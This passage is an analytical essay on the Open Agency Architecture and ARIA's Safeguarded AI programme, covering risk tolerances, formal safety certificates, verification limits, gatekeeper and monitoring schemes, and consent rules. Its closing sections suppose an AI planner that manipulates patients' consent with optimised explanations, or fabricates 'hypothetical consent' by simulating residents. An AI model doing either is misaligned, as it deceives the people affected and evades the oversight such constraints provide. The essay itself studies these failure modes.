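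The FAA generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient for catastrophic failures, because the methods are uncertain. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. An equivalent rule for the OAA would give some protection against errors in the world-model. For example, the coalition could require that no single mistaken assumption in the model can turn an approved plan into a disaster.

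### Societal risk curves for AI

ARIA proposed adapting FN-curves, which are used for nuclear power and aviation, to high-stakes AI. In October 2024, while Dalrymple was still directing the programme, it offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for research on governing Safeguarded AI. One of the suggested problems was how to elicit these curves, which ARIA called "societal risk curves" and wanted to use to guide safety evaluations, fairness criteria and decisions about deployment.

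A curve would replace the single tolerance ε with a function ε(*N*). For every number of deaths *N*, the specification would require

max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(at least *N* deaths in a year | π) ≤ ε(*N*).

The plan that might kill 10 million people at once would then face a much lower limit than a plan that might kill one. How much lower depends on the slope. Suppose the curve passes through HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if the curve is gentle, or a hundred times rarer if it is steep.

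| Deaths in one event | Gentle curve, 0.01/*N* | Steep curve, 0.5/*N*² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10 million | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |

HSE would not endorse this use of its figure, because it says that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. But any curve for AI would have to extend to extinction, where the two curves here differ by a factor of about 160 million despite giving the same value for a factory accident. People can discuss whether they would accept one disaster in 5,000 years, but it is much harder to see how a survey or a citizens' panel could choose between the two numbers in the bottom row.

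FN-curves also cover only deaths. Including harms such as stolen data, a broken arm or a manipulated belief would require either a separate curve for each or a way to convert them into fractions of a death.

### Attempts to set thresholds since 2025

Recent work on companies' risk management has produced more methods for setting a risk tolerance than actual numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and recommends eventually expressing it as probability multiplied by severity. Until that is practical, developers could describe the severity with a scenario and give it a probability, such as "at most a 0.0001 chance a year that our model causes a week-long national blackout". The framework found that no developer had explicitly set a tolerance this way. Developers' choices of safeguards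 implied one, but most outsiders could not tell what it was.

Later assessments found little change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% both for stating a quantitative tolerance and for the easier version that combines scenarios with probabilities. That developer had only identified capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the industry mostly relies on such capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds specify when a developer must add safeguards, but not what probability of disaster is acceptable once the safeguards are in place.

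Many developers also judge marginal risk (the risk that a new model adds to some baseline), and they choose different baselines. If each of ten successive models adds 0.0001 to the yearly risk and each developer compares its model only with the one before, every release looks acceptable while the total rises by 0.001. A fixed baseline and a shared risk budget would prevent this.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) gathered experts from government, industry, academia and civil society to begin work on common risk tiers, so that people could compare one developer's risks with another's. It left a complete standard to further work.

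### A bruise, a death and extinction

Different violations need different risk tolerances. If the maximum allowed probability were 0.0001 for both a bruise and a death, a robot that helps people out of bed would fail, because it is bound to bruise somebody over a year. A limit loose enough for the robot to pass would be far too loose for deaths.

Multiplying probability by severity removes this problem for ordinary harms. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 expected deaths and a bruise counts as one ten-thousandth of a death. Then a plan may cause one bruise for certain, or one death with probability 0.0001. This is the expected-harm rule that Nozick considered, and his objection applies to it. The rule allows the AI to knowingly bruise somebody without consent, which the boundary constraint was supposed to prevent. The aviation approach sets a separate limit for each class of harm, so the specification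 needs no exchange rate between them, but someone has to justify four or five limits instead of one.

A conventional risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that in such an assessment the severity of an existential catastrophe appears to be infinite. Any positive probability would then make the risk infinite, so no plan with any chance of causing extinction could pass. Using a finite severity, such as 8 billion deaths, avoids this problem but leaves out everyone who would have lived later.

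A strict limit on extinction risk can also rule out plans that would make humanity safer, if humanity is already in danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Suppose the true figure is 10% if nobody acts, and an OAA plan would remove that danger but has a 1% chance of causing extinction itself. The plan would cut the total risk from 10% to 1%, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would reject it because its own risk is a hundred times that limit. It would still fail if we counted only the futures in which humanity would otherwise have survived, which lowers its own risk to about 0.9% if the two dangers are independent.

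This is a strong argument against taking a tolerance from aviation, where grounding an unsafe aircraft leaves its passengers alive. But it depends on the 10%, which is much less certain than anything in an aircraft's safety analysis. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects any use of such forecasts. If a coalition could relax its limit by citing a high enough forecast, the limit would not constrain it. HSE allows emergency services to take normally intolerable risks for a short time while saving lives. Ending the acute risk period is an emergency by definition, so a similar exception in the OAA would cover the plans that the constraint is most needed to stop.

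Setting the limit relative to background risk would not avoid the dispute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, listed in *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, restrict a power plant to adding less than 0.1% to the background risk of early death or cancer. Applying the same fraction to Hinton's estimate gives a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for extinction. Someone who puts the background risk at one in a million would get a tolerance of 10⁻⁹.

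### Who sets the number

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. AI has no equivalent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that the idea of an arms race has taken the place of such limits, and that its promoters accept lower safety standards to adopt AI faster. HSE acknowledges that a society may tolerate different risks in war and in peace. But if the limit for AI loosened whenever governments felt threatened, it would be weakest when they were most tempted to use powerful AI.

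*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements, and they generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They favoured several types of threshold for different purposes. In ARIA's current thesis, Ammann likewise wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks, but she leaves open how to make their choice legitimate for everyone it affects. An OAA plan could impose risks on people in countries that never joined the coalition. HSE's stricter limit for the public is the closer precedent for them, though they would have no Parliament in which to discuss it.

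Deliberation may also end in disagreement. Suppose half the stakeholders would accept a 0.001 chance of a violation and the other half only 0.000001. The ordinary average is about 0.0005, which depends almost entirely on the bolder group's figure. The geometric mean, which averages the exponents, is about 0.00003. Under either average, stakeholders could shift the result by exaggerating. Taking the strictest figure protects the cautious group completely, but lets a single stakeholder block every plan by insisting on zero. In its 2024 call, ARIA asked for bargaining methods that could handle irreconcilable differences in risk tolerance as well as in goals, but using such a method to set the tolerance would mean bargaining over the limit that no bargain may cross.

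## Whether plans can be proved to respect boundaries

Once the stakeholders settle on a tolerance, somebody must prove that a plan stays within it. The resulting certificate assumes that the world behaves in one of the ways the world-model allows, which no proof can establish. Under that assumption, it guarantees that the policy violates the specification with probability at most ε.

### A medicine cart beside a hospital bed

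Ammann's thesis names several kinds of certificate, including barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales. A small example shows the idea behind both.

Suppose a robotic cart waits beside a patient's bed. Its distance from the patient, *d*, is measured in steps of 10 centimetres, and touching the patient (*d* = 0) counts as a boundary violation. A wall stops the cart from going beyond 10 steps. Each second, the controller tries to move the cart one step away from the patient. The cart moves as intended with probability 0.8 (or stays put if it is already at the wall) and slips one step towards the patient with probability 0.2. The cart starts at 7 steps, and the tolerated probability of a violation within one minute is 0.0001.

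The certificate is a function that gives each distance a danger score:

*B*(*d*) = 0.25ᵈ

Contact scores 1, and the starting position scores 0.25⁷, or about 0.000061. The checker has to work out how the score changes, on average, in one second. Anywhere between the patient and the wall, the expected score after the next step is

0.8 × 0.25ᵈ⁺¹ + 0.2 × 0.25ᵈ⁻¹ = 0.25ᵈ,

so on average it doesn't change. At the wall the cart can only stay or slip closer, and the expected score rises by 0.6 × 0.25¹⁰, or about 0.00000057. If we freeze the score at the moment of any contact, its expected value after 60 seconds is therefore at most

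0.000061 + 60 × 0.00000057 ≈ 0.000095.

Contact scores 1 and no score is negative, so the probability of contact is at most the expected score. The bound is just under the tolerance, so the plan passes.

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. The cart's score can rise slightly on average at the wall, so its certificate is valid only for a limited time. The bound passes 0.0001 after 68 seconds, and for a full hour it is 0.0021. A cart that never moved would satisfy the safety requirement without delivering any medicine. A reach-avoid supermartingale adds the requirement that the score keep falling, by some fixed amount on average, until the system reaches a target. It therefore proves that the cart reaches its target as well as that it probably touches nobody.

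The hard part is finding *B*. Here 0.25 is just 0.2 divided by 0.8, but nobody could guess a formula for a neural network steering a real cart. Ammann proposes training a second network to serve as the certificate, since checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. When a check fails, the next round of search uses the counterexample. Checking can still take a lot of computation. The cart has ten distances to check, but a machine described by six variables, each divided into 100 intervals, has a trillion combinations. Branch-and-bound can rule out many of them at once, though how many depends on the system.

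Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the floor, and the chance of slipping towards the patient is 0.3. The arithmetic in the certificate is still correct, but the real probability of contact within the minute is more than 0.002, over twenty times the tolerance. The checker would reject the plan only if the modellers had included wet floors in the credal set. The model also treats the patient as a fixed point at distance zero, so it doesn't account for the patient rolling over or reaching for a glass of water.

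### How large the verified systems are

The best-known proofs are about software. *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity*, a funding call that ARIA published on 20 May 2026, reports how much work two of them took. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components in working vehicles, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers.

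Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that the best methods for verifying neural networks could handle a million neurons in 2022, up from about a hundred in 2017. But the OAA would have to verify agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they said that model-checking for such agents worked only in simple environments. They weren't sure it could be scaled up within a few years.

Language models have since begun to write verified programs. ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications in three languages for writing code with proofs. Off-the-shelf models produced a verified program for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. Later models probably do better. Writing unverified code is still much easier for them. In a test that Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a human engineer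 an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

None of these systems includes a person. Their proofs cover what a program or a network does, whereas a boundary constraint concerns what happens to somebody else. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's critique of the field, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, explained why the second is so much harder to prove. A program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions. To prove that it never sends a sequence of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody's old database server, one would need a description of every way the rest of the world can break. Even this example involves only software acting on software, where both sides are known exactly.

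Biology is much further off. Dickson cites a 2022 simulation of a single minimal cell, with two billion atoms, that covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

ARIA's plans are a better guide to how far off such proofs are, because a boundary constraint doesn't require a model of every atom. Ammann lists epidemiology and macroeconomic modelling among the programme's possible applications, and both involve large numbers of people. But she writes that the goal in such fields is "not certified autonomy", and that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic doesn't contradict itself or the other models it is joined to, but it could still be wrong about how people behave, and a plan certified against it could then kill people.

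Of the projects already funded, one on pharmaceutical supply chains probably comes closest to a world-model that includes institutions. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes. These models cover deliveries and stock, and presumably represent a hospital as a place that orders drugs. A boundary specification would also need to represent the hospital's authority over its own records and staff.

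### Cheaper proofs and the same assumptions

Nobody has to trust the AI that searches for a proof, because a small program, the kernel, checks whether the proof is valid. Dalrymple also pointed out, in ARIA's note on the change of direction, that a kernel gives AI developers a training signal that is hard to cheat. A proof has to cover all cases, whereas a model can learn to pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem.

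Robin Young makes a theoretical objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every instance quickly. This is less of a problem for the OAA because anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, and the OAA leaves the slow work of finding one to untrusted AI. Designers can also avoid the worst instances. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, replied to Dickson that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer for kernels and firewalls, but it doesn't help with patients, towns and governments, which nobody designed to be verified.

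Faster proof search also doesn't shorten the rest of the work. Suppose a ten-year project spends eight years on proofs and two on the model and the specification. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over two years, nearly all of it spent on the parts that people have to get right. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, and one strand of the programme is about helping people audit them. AI can help draft these too, but a kernel can't detect whether a draft left out wet floors.

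In its call, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that a threat model may omit real attacks, and that the assumptions behind a proof may fail in deployment. It therefore does not rely on proofs alone, and is budgeting £2 million to £3 million for an independent red team. Each project works in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the red team tries to break it for one, and the last week is for deciding what to attempt next.

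### Can a model be wrong and still safe?

Dickson's critique starts from the gap between symbols and the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

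Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. By 2024, after years of work, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He concludes that guarantees will cover at best a rough approximation of the world for a short time.

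Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. A sound overapproximation is a model that allows everything that can really happen, along with some things that can't, so a plan that is safe in the model is also safe in reality. Such a model doesn't need complete starting data either. The cart's certificate holds for any starting distance of 7 steps or more, so a nurse doesn't have to measure the distance exactly.

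The cart also shows how such a model can still hold when the floor is wet. Instead of using slipping probabilities, the model can assume only that the cart never moves more than one step a second and that a brake stops it within one further step. If the brake comes on whenever the cart reaches distance 2, the cart stops at distance 1 or sooner, whether the floor is wet or dry. Ammann describes a similar arrangement in which an advanced controller can take any action as long as a simpler backup could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead, which partly answers Dickson's complaint about short periods.

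Treating the patient this way is less useful. A sound model has to allow for the patient reaching out at any moment, so the cart must stay beyond arm's length and can't hand over the medicine. Speech is even harder to handle. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows that any sentence might persuade the patient of anything, no conversation can be proved to respect the patient's boundaries. A narrower model needs a justification for what it leaves out. If nobody can provide one, the remaining option is Dalrymple's suggestion that superhuman systems should not communicate with people at all.

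Another critic called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, and added that runtime monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. The second point is wrong because the guarantee depends on the model, and a runtime monitor tests the model by checking its predictions against incoming data. If the predictions and data diverge, the backup takes over.

But monitors can be slow to detect a wet floor. In one minute, the cart is expected to slip towards the patient about 12 times on a dry floor and 18 times on a wet one. An alarm set at 22 slips per minute would rarely sound by mistake, but it would also miss most wet floors. A moisture sensor would work better, but only if the designers had anticipated that moisture could be a problem.

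The two sides also disagree about what the proposal promises. Dickson thought its advocates wanted failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, now the programme's science and technology lead, replied that the approach aims for a quantified limit on the probability of harm, which may be above zero. This is true of the OAA, whose tolerance is a positive number.

DNA synthesis is a harder case to settle. Dickson argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A commenter called this a straw man because advocates had proposed narrower checks, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Such a check is much more feasible, but it wouldn't stop an unlisted pathogen. Dickson also quotes the 2024 paper as proposing to keep a sequence's "risk of harmful applications" below a bound, which does require a model of what the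 sequence does to people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a model is far beyond current biology. He favours verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

Omohundro is more hopeful about the science, arguing that the fundamental laws of everyday physics are already known and that engineers have formal models grounded in them. Another commenter replied that engineers usually fit those models to measurements rather than deriving them from lower-level laws. Somebody who knew only quantum field theory couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. The OAA's world-model is supposed to link chemistry to factories and factories to towns, so a proof that spans them needs a limit on the error at every link. Measurements can supply that limit where they are plentiful, but they help less with a plan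 to change the whole world's situation, which nobody has tried before.

Dickson's last objection is that even a correct proof may not describe the machine actually in use. A buyer can check the argument that a synthesiser is safe but can't easily check that the synthesiser they have contains the circuits described in the proof. He expects such guarantees to require continuous physical inspection. Ammann's thesis treats this as an open problem and points to cryptography and supply-chain security for partial solutions. In the OAA, the same problem would arise between governments, since each would need to know that the policy running in another country's data centre is the one everyone approved.

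### The robot factory and the missing prototypes

A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked how the OAA would build and run a highly efficient robot factory, designed by a superintelligent system, and prove it safe. The reviewer found this implausible, and thought that AI would have to manage at least this much to be useful. The objection applies to both the simulation and the proof. The reviewer also doubted the cost of the world-model, which Dalrymple accepted would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but believed would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

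The defenders' methods look workable for part of the factory. Engineers could put the robots behind a fence and prove that no robot moves while somebody is inside, assuming only a top speed and a working brake. They wouldn't need a theory of the whole plant. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. Its designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat, the hardest part, with three extra springs. The model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had proved a limit on the model's error.

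However, a proof about the fence doesn't cover what the factory's products do beyond it. The factory's robots will work in kitchens and warehouses, and the reviewer also asked about household robots and about software that people run on their own computers. A safety proof for these products would have to cover all the places they end up. The OAA could refuse to make such products, but then the coalition would have to end the acute risk period without them.

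The reviewer advised building small prototypes early to test the doubtful steps, since they would probably fail. Kolly and Segerie had scheduled some for the third quarter of 2023 in their roadmap. About two years after the roadmap, one of the two authors went through the list of planned prototypes.

| Task for 2023 | The co-author's verdict |
|---|---|
| Theory of a common language for world-models | In progress at ARIA, with a large team of mathematicians |
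| AI heuristics to guide the proof search | Not done |
| A toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", then a model of smart electricity grids | Not done |
| Language models that write models in PRISM, an existing modelling language | More or less available already |

The co-author argued that if the game was simple, somebody should have built it by then, and if it wasn't, people ought to know. The task may not have been well defined. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year couldn't work out what the phrase meant and reported that Vanessa Kosoy, who created the theory, couldn't either. Another commenter guessed that it meant testing the whole safety workflow inside a video game, and that ARIA had skipped games and gone straight to physical systems. An update to that comment added that ARIA did request a video game in a later funding call.

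A toy example as small as the medicine cart is easy to build and would not impress the critics. They would learn more from a game with simulated people whose boundaries a planner could violate in ways the designers had not listed. If the certificates still held after a second team searched for gaps, that would be some evidence for the OAA's harder claims.

The language for writing world-models was still unfinished in May 2026. Ammann's thesis describes it as something the programme aims to deliver. It has to combine discrete with continuous systems, and ordinary probabilities with credal sets. She compares the most ambitious version to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases.

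### What happened to the programme

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. The original plan was to demonstrate a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI act only when a verifier has approved the action. The demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only with such a gatekeeper. The programme had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems to use them, and applications. In April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on the applications strand to provide quantitative guarantees in safety-critical settings.

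The machine-learning strand ended abruptly. In ARIA's November 2025 note, Dalrymple said each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. Many of the skills ARIA was about to pay a team to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. When he told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

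ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications to physical systems such as power grids and factories, though it let the existing projects finish. The programme page attributes this to the pace of AI, which it says had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The gatekeeper was supposed to be a safer way to release such AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. If developers release it as a chatbot anyway, demonstrating the safer way would have less effect.

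Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, also concludes in her thesis that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely", so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a serious setback for the OAA, because even a proof method that works perfectly can't end the acute risk period if the leading developers don't use it. The 2023 roadmap depended on AI companies committing to the approach by 2028 at the latest and on an international consortium starting to build it by 2029. Kolly and Segerie also expected that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year.

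Cybersecurity is the first focus of the new plan. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA offered £20 million in May 2026 and is now spending £22 million on eight projects. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The whole programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

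These projects also verify the defenses at a boundary instead of the plan that might cross it. The OAA would prove that an AI's plan does not break into a hospital's computers, which requires a model of the hospital and of everything the plan might do to it. A verified firewall protects the hospital against any attacker who sends data through it, and its designers don't need a model of the attacker. This approach could have helped Hugging Face, where the intruders got in through flaws in software that processed data from outside. But a firewall can't protect a patient from a cart, and ARIA's call leaves out attacks that work by deceiving people or exploiting misconfigured systems. The attacks that remain in scope account for an estimated 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

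## Consent as a waiver of a boundary constraint

A boundary constraint that forbade every breach of the human body would block surgery. Dalrymple raised this case himself in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a cancerous tumour. Without some rule for consent, neither the patient nor the surgeon could stop an overzealous boundary-protector from blocking the incision.

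Such a rule would also narrow the gap Dalrymple conceded over cancer. It would allow the system to operate on a tumour with the patient's consent, although the list of prohibitions would not require it to.

Dalrymple hoped for more than an exception for surgeons. In Critch's idea of "boundary protocols", a boundary comes with a procedure for crossing it. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) gives the example of Alex, who wants to hug his boss in a culture where people don't touch one another without consent, so the protocol is to ask first. In the most ambitious form of the idea, as Dalrymple's interlocutor summarised it, an agent could make all cooperation with other agents safe by finding and following the right protocol.

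Dalrymple thought this would be "strictly superior" to his own version of boundaries if it worked. A bare boundary doesn't distinguish a surgeon from a mugger, because both put a knife through skin, whereas a protocol takes into account what happened before the cut. But Dalrymple didn't see how to work out the mathematical details, and he hoped Critch would. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution*, a post from the same month, February 2024, noted that Critch had not written about the idea online.

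The steps of consent are easy to describe mathematically. A boundary can start closed, move to "asked" when somebody makes a request, open for a stated purpose after a yes, and close again when the purpose is complete or the person withdraws consent. A small program could check a log of events against those steps. It is harder to decide which physical events count as a request or a yes. Critch's decision rules don't settle this, because a blackmail victim who gives in is also following a decision rule.

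### A candidate rule

Suppose the verifier ignores a crossing if the affected party has agreed to that crossing, knowing its risks, through an approved channel, and has not withdrawn. Let *X* be the event that a plan crosses a protected boundary, and *A* the event that a valid agreement covers the crossing. The constraint becomes

max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(*X* and not *A* | π) ≤ ε.

A plan can satisfy the constraint without predicting anyone's answer. If the plan is to ask each patient and operate only on those who agree, no boundary is crossed when a patient refuses, and the crossing is not a violation when a patient agrees. The remaining risk comes from mistakes, such as operating on the wrong person. If a plan instead skips the question and operates on everyone who would probably agree, and 99% of them would, each operation has a 1% chance of being a violation, which is 100 times a tolerance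 of 0.0001.

According to Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, philosophers most often explain this power of agreement by appealing to the autonomy of the person who consents. He calls the resulting picture of consent the "Gate Opener". The image suits a boundary constraint well, but a specification also has to define what the consent permits and when it ends.

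**Scope.** In the Minnesota case *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. He did it skilfully, but the court held that operating without her consent was a battery. An AI planner could exceed its permission in subtler ways. The patient agrees to a description, such as "remove the tumour", while the plan specifies every cut. Many sequences of cuts fit the description, and the planner will choose whichever scores best on its own objective, perhaps one that also removes healthy tissue for research. Elicitors would have to show the patient several versions of the operation to find out which ones the agreement covers.

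**Knowledge of the risks.** *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2015) concerned a diabetic woman whose obstetrician had not told her of a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician believed that most women would ask for a caesarean if they knew. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was severely injured. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. A planner would repeat the obstetrician's mistake if it deliberately withheld information that might change a person's decision to consent.

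Agreeing to a risk is also different from agreeing to the harm. Suppose a patient accepts a 1% chance of nerve damage and the damage occurs. If the specification treats the injury as a crossing without consent, the operation fails a tolerance of 0.0001, and so does most surgery. If it treats the injury as covered whatever the cause, the patient has no protection against a drunk surgeon. A better test compares the risk the patient runs with the risk the patient accepted:

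max over *P* ∈ *K* of *P*(injury | π) ≤ *r*,

where *r* is the probability that the patient heard and agreed to. A drunk surgeon might raise the left-hand side to 5%, which would void the agreement. The credal set makes this test demanding. If one model in the set puts the risk at 3%, the patient has to hear 3%, and some patients will turn down an operation that was really safer than that.

Permission leaves no physical trace of its own, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. An approved channel for giving permission creates one, such as a record that the patient signs in front of an independent witness. But the record then becomes worth forging, so the specification has to protect the register of agreements about as strictly as it protects the patient's skin.

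A patient can withdraw consent on the way to the operating theatre but not under anaesthetic, and stopping an operation halfway through may be more dangerous than finishing it. A withdrawal therefore has to take effect at the next point where the system can stop safely, and the patient needs to know in advance where those points are. The system must also not interfere with the decision to withdraw. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes a similar argument from Critch that an AI must not tamper with people's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that make them less able to decide for themselves whether to correct it.

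The candidate rule still lacks a condition that refusing must be safe. Critch makes the related point that a fallback option in a negotiation means little unless the parties have a protected place to walk away to. For consent, the condition could be that refusing leaves people no worse off than if nobody had asked. Suppose an AI that runs a village's water supply asks to put microphones in every home. If the villagers suspect they would lose their water by refusing, their agreement isn't valid consent. A patient with a tumour also has a terrible alternative to agreeing to surgery, but the surgeon didn't create it, so the patient's consent is valid. If the surgeon were an AI that had driven the town's only other hospital out of business, whether the consent was valid would depend on the baseline for harm.

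### What nobody can take back

Some boundary crossings leave nobody able to withdraw consent. *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* distinguishes these from ordinary violations. A forced injection of harmless saline violates a boundary, but the person can still defend it afterwards. A deadly poison dissolves the boundary, because it destroys the person's capacity to control anything. A commenter asked whether repeated violations, such as several forced saline injections every day, could have the same effect. Repetition also matters for consent. Someone who agrees to one injection at a time may never have considered a year of them, so the request should describe the whole series.

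Euthanasia satisfies the candidate rule if a competent adult asks for it, understands it, and does not change their mind. Dutch law permits it under further conditions, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement and a second doctor's opinion. It also allows doctors to act on a written request made in advance. In 2016 a Dutch doctor followed such a request from a woman who by then had severe dementia. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee, and when she stirred during the final injection, relatives held her down. Dutch courts cleared the doctor of criminal wrongdoing. It is unclear whether the case satisfies the candidate rule, because the woman's movement could have been a withdrawal of consent, a reflex, or a protest by someone who no longer understood what she had asked for.

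Opponents of euthanasia would reject the agreement even without that ambiguity, because they believe people cannot consent to being killed. A defender of boundaries in the compilation similarly said that consent resolves the surgeon's case but "does not always nullify" a violation. The definition of a boundary doesn't specify which prohibitions a person can waive, so the stakeholders would need to decide separately. (Economists have also proposed waivable rights as an answer to Amartya Sen's paradox about individual liberty.) The prohibition on existential catastrophe should not be waivable, because each person can waive only the protection of their own boundary and a catastrophe crosses everyone's.

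### Answering for someone else

An unconscious patient or a small child cannot consent. If the specification accepted only their own consent, it would forbid an operation that could save them. Proxy consent comes from somebody with authority to answer on another's behalf, such as a parent. Hypothetical consent is the answer the person would have given.

Proxies often mispredict that answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed studies that asked patients which treatments they would want and asked their relatives or other representatives to guess the patients' answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. A specification that required a proxy to match the patient's wishes with 99.99% reliability would therefore accept almost no proxies.

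So a proxy's authority has to rest partly on the patient's interests. Parents can agree to have their child's appendix removed, even if a three-year-old would say no, because the operation is good for the child, but they cannot agree to sell the child's kidney. A rule for proxies therefore needs a test of the patient's interests as well as a signature, and it should exclude proxies who gain from consenting, including the AI that would carry out the plan.

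Hypothetical consent is more dangerous because an AI could produce it so easily. A system with a good model of a town could simulate every resident overnight and report that 97% of them would agree to a plan. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the problem with relying on hypothetical consent in *The Original Position* (1973), a review of John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls had asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't justify forcing him to sell at that price on Wednesday.

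A simulated yes can still be evidence of what somebody wants. Surgeons who operate on an unconscious patient after a car crash don't have the patient's agreement. They rely on the danger of waiting, the impossibility of asking, and their best guess about the patient's wishes. The specification could allow emergency treatment on the same grounds, but only until the patient can answer. It would also have to stop a planner from deliberately timing a question for when nobody can answer it, for example by scheduling a decision for the middle of the night.

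Critch also uses hypothetical agreement when no physical barrier or social convention protects a boundary. He asks whether the parties would have agreed behind a veil of ignorance to respect it. Dworkin's objection is less serious here because Critch would use the imagined agreement to protect people, so a mistake would mean protecting somebody who had no claim to protection. The objection is more serious when imagined agreement is used to remove protection, such as by operating on somebody because of a prediction that they would consent.

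### Agreement that the planner produces

A system that asks for consent still has a reason to influence the answer. Dalrymple's account of boundaries doesn't restrict ordinary speech, so the specification permits the system to persuade people by talking to them. A commenter on *boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* compared membranes to filters that an agent sets for itself, and pointed out that manipulation can lead the agent to let harmful things through.

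Suppose a planner's objective rewards completed operations, and 60% of patients agree to the operation after a neutral explanation, while 75% agree after an explanation optimised to get their agreement. The planner will use the optimised explanation, and the constraint will show no violation, because every patient who has the operation has agreed to it.

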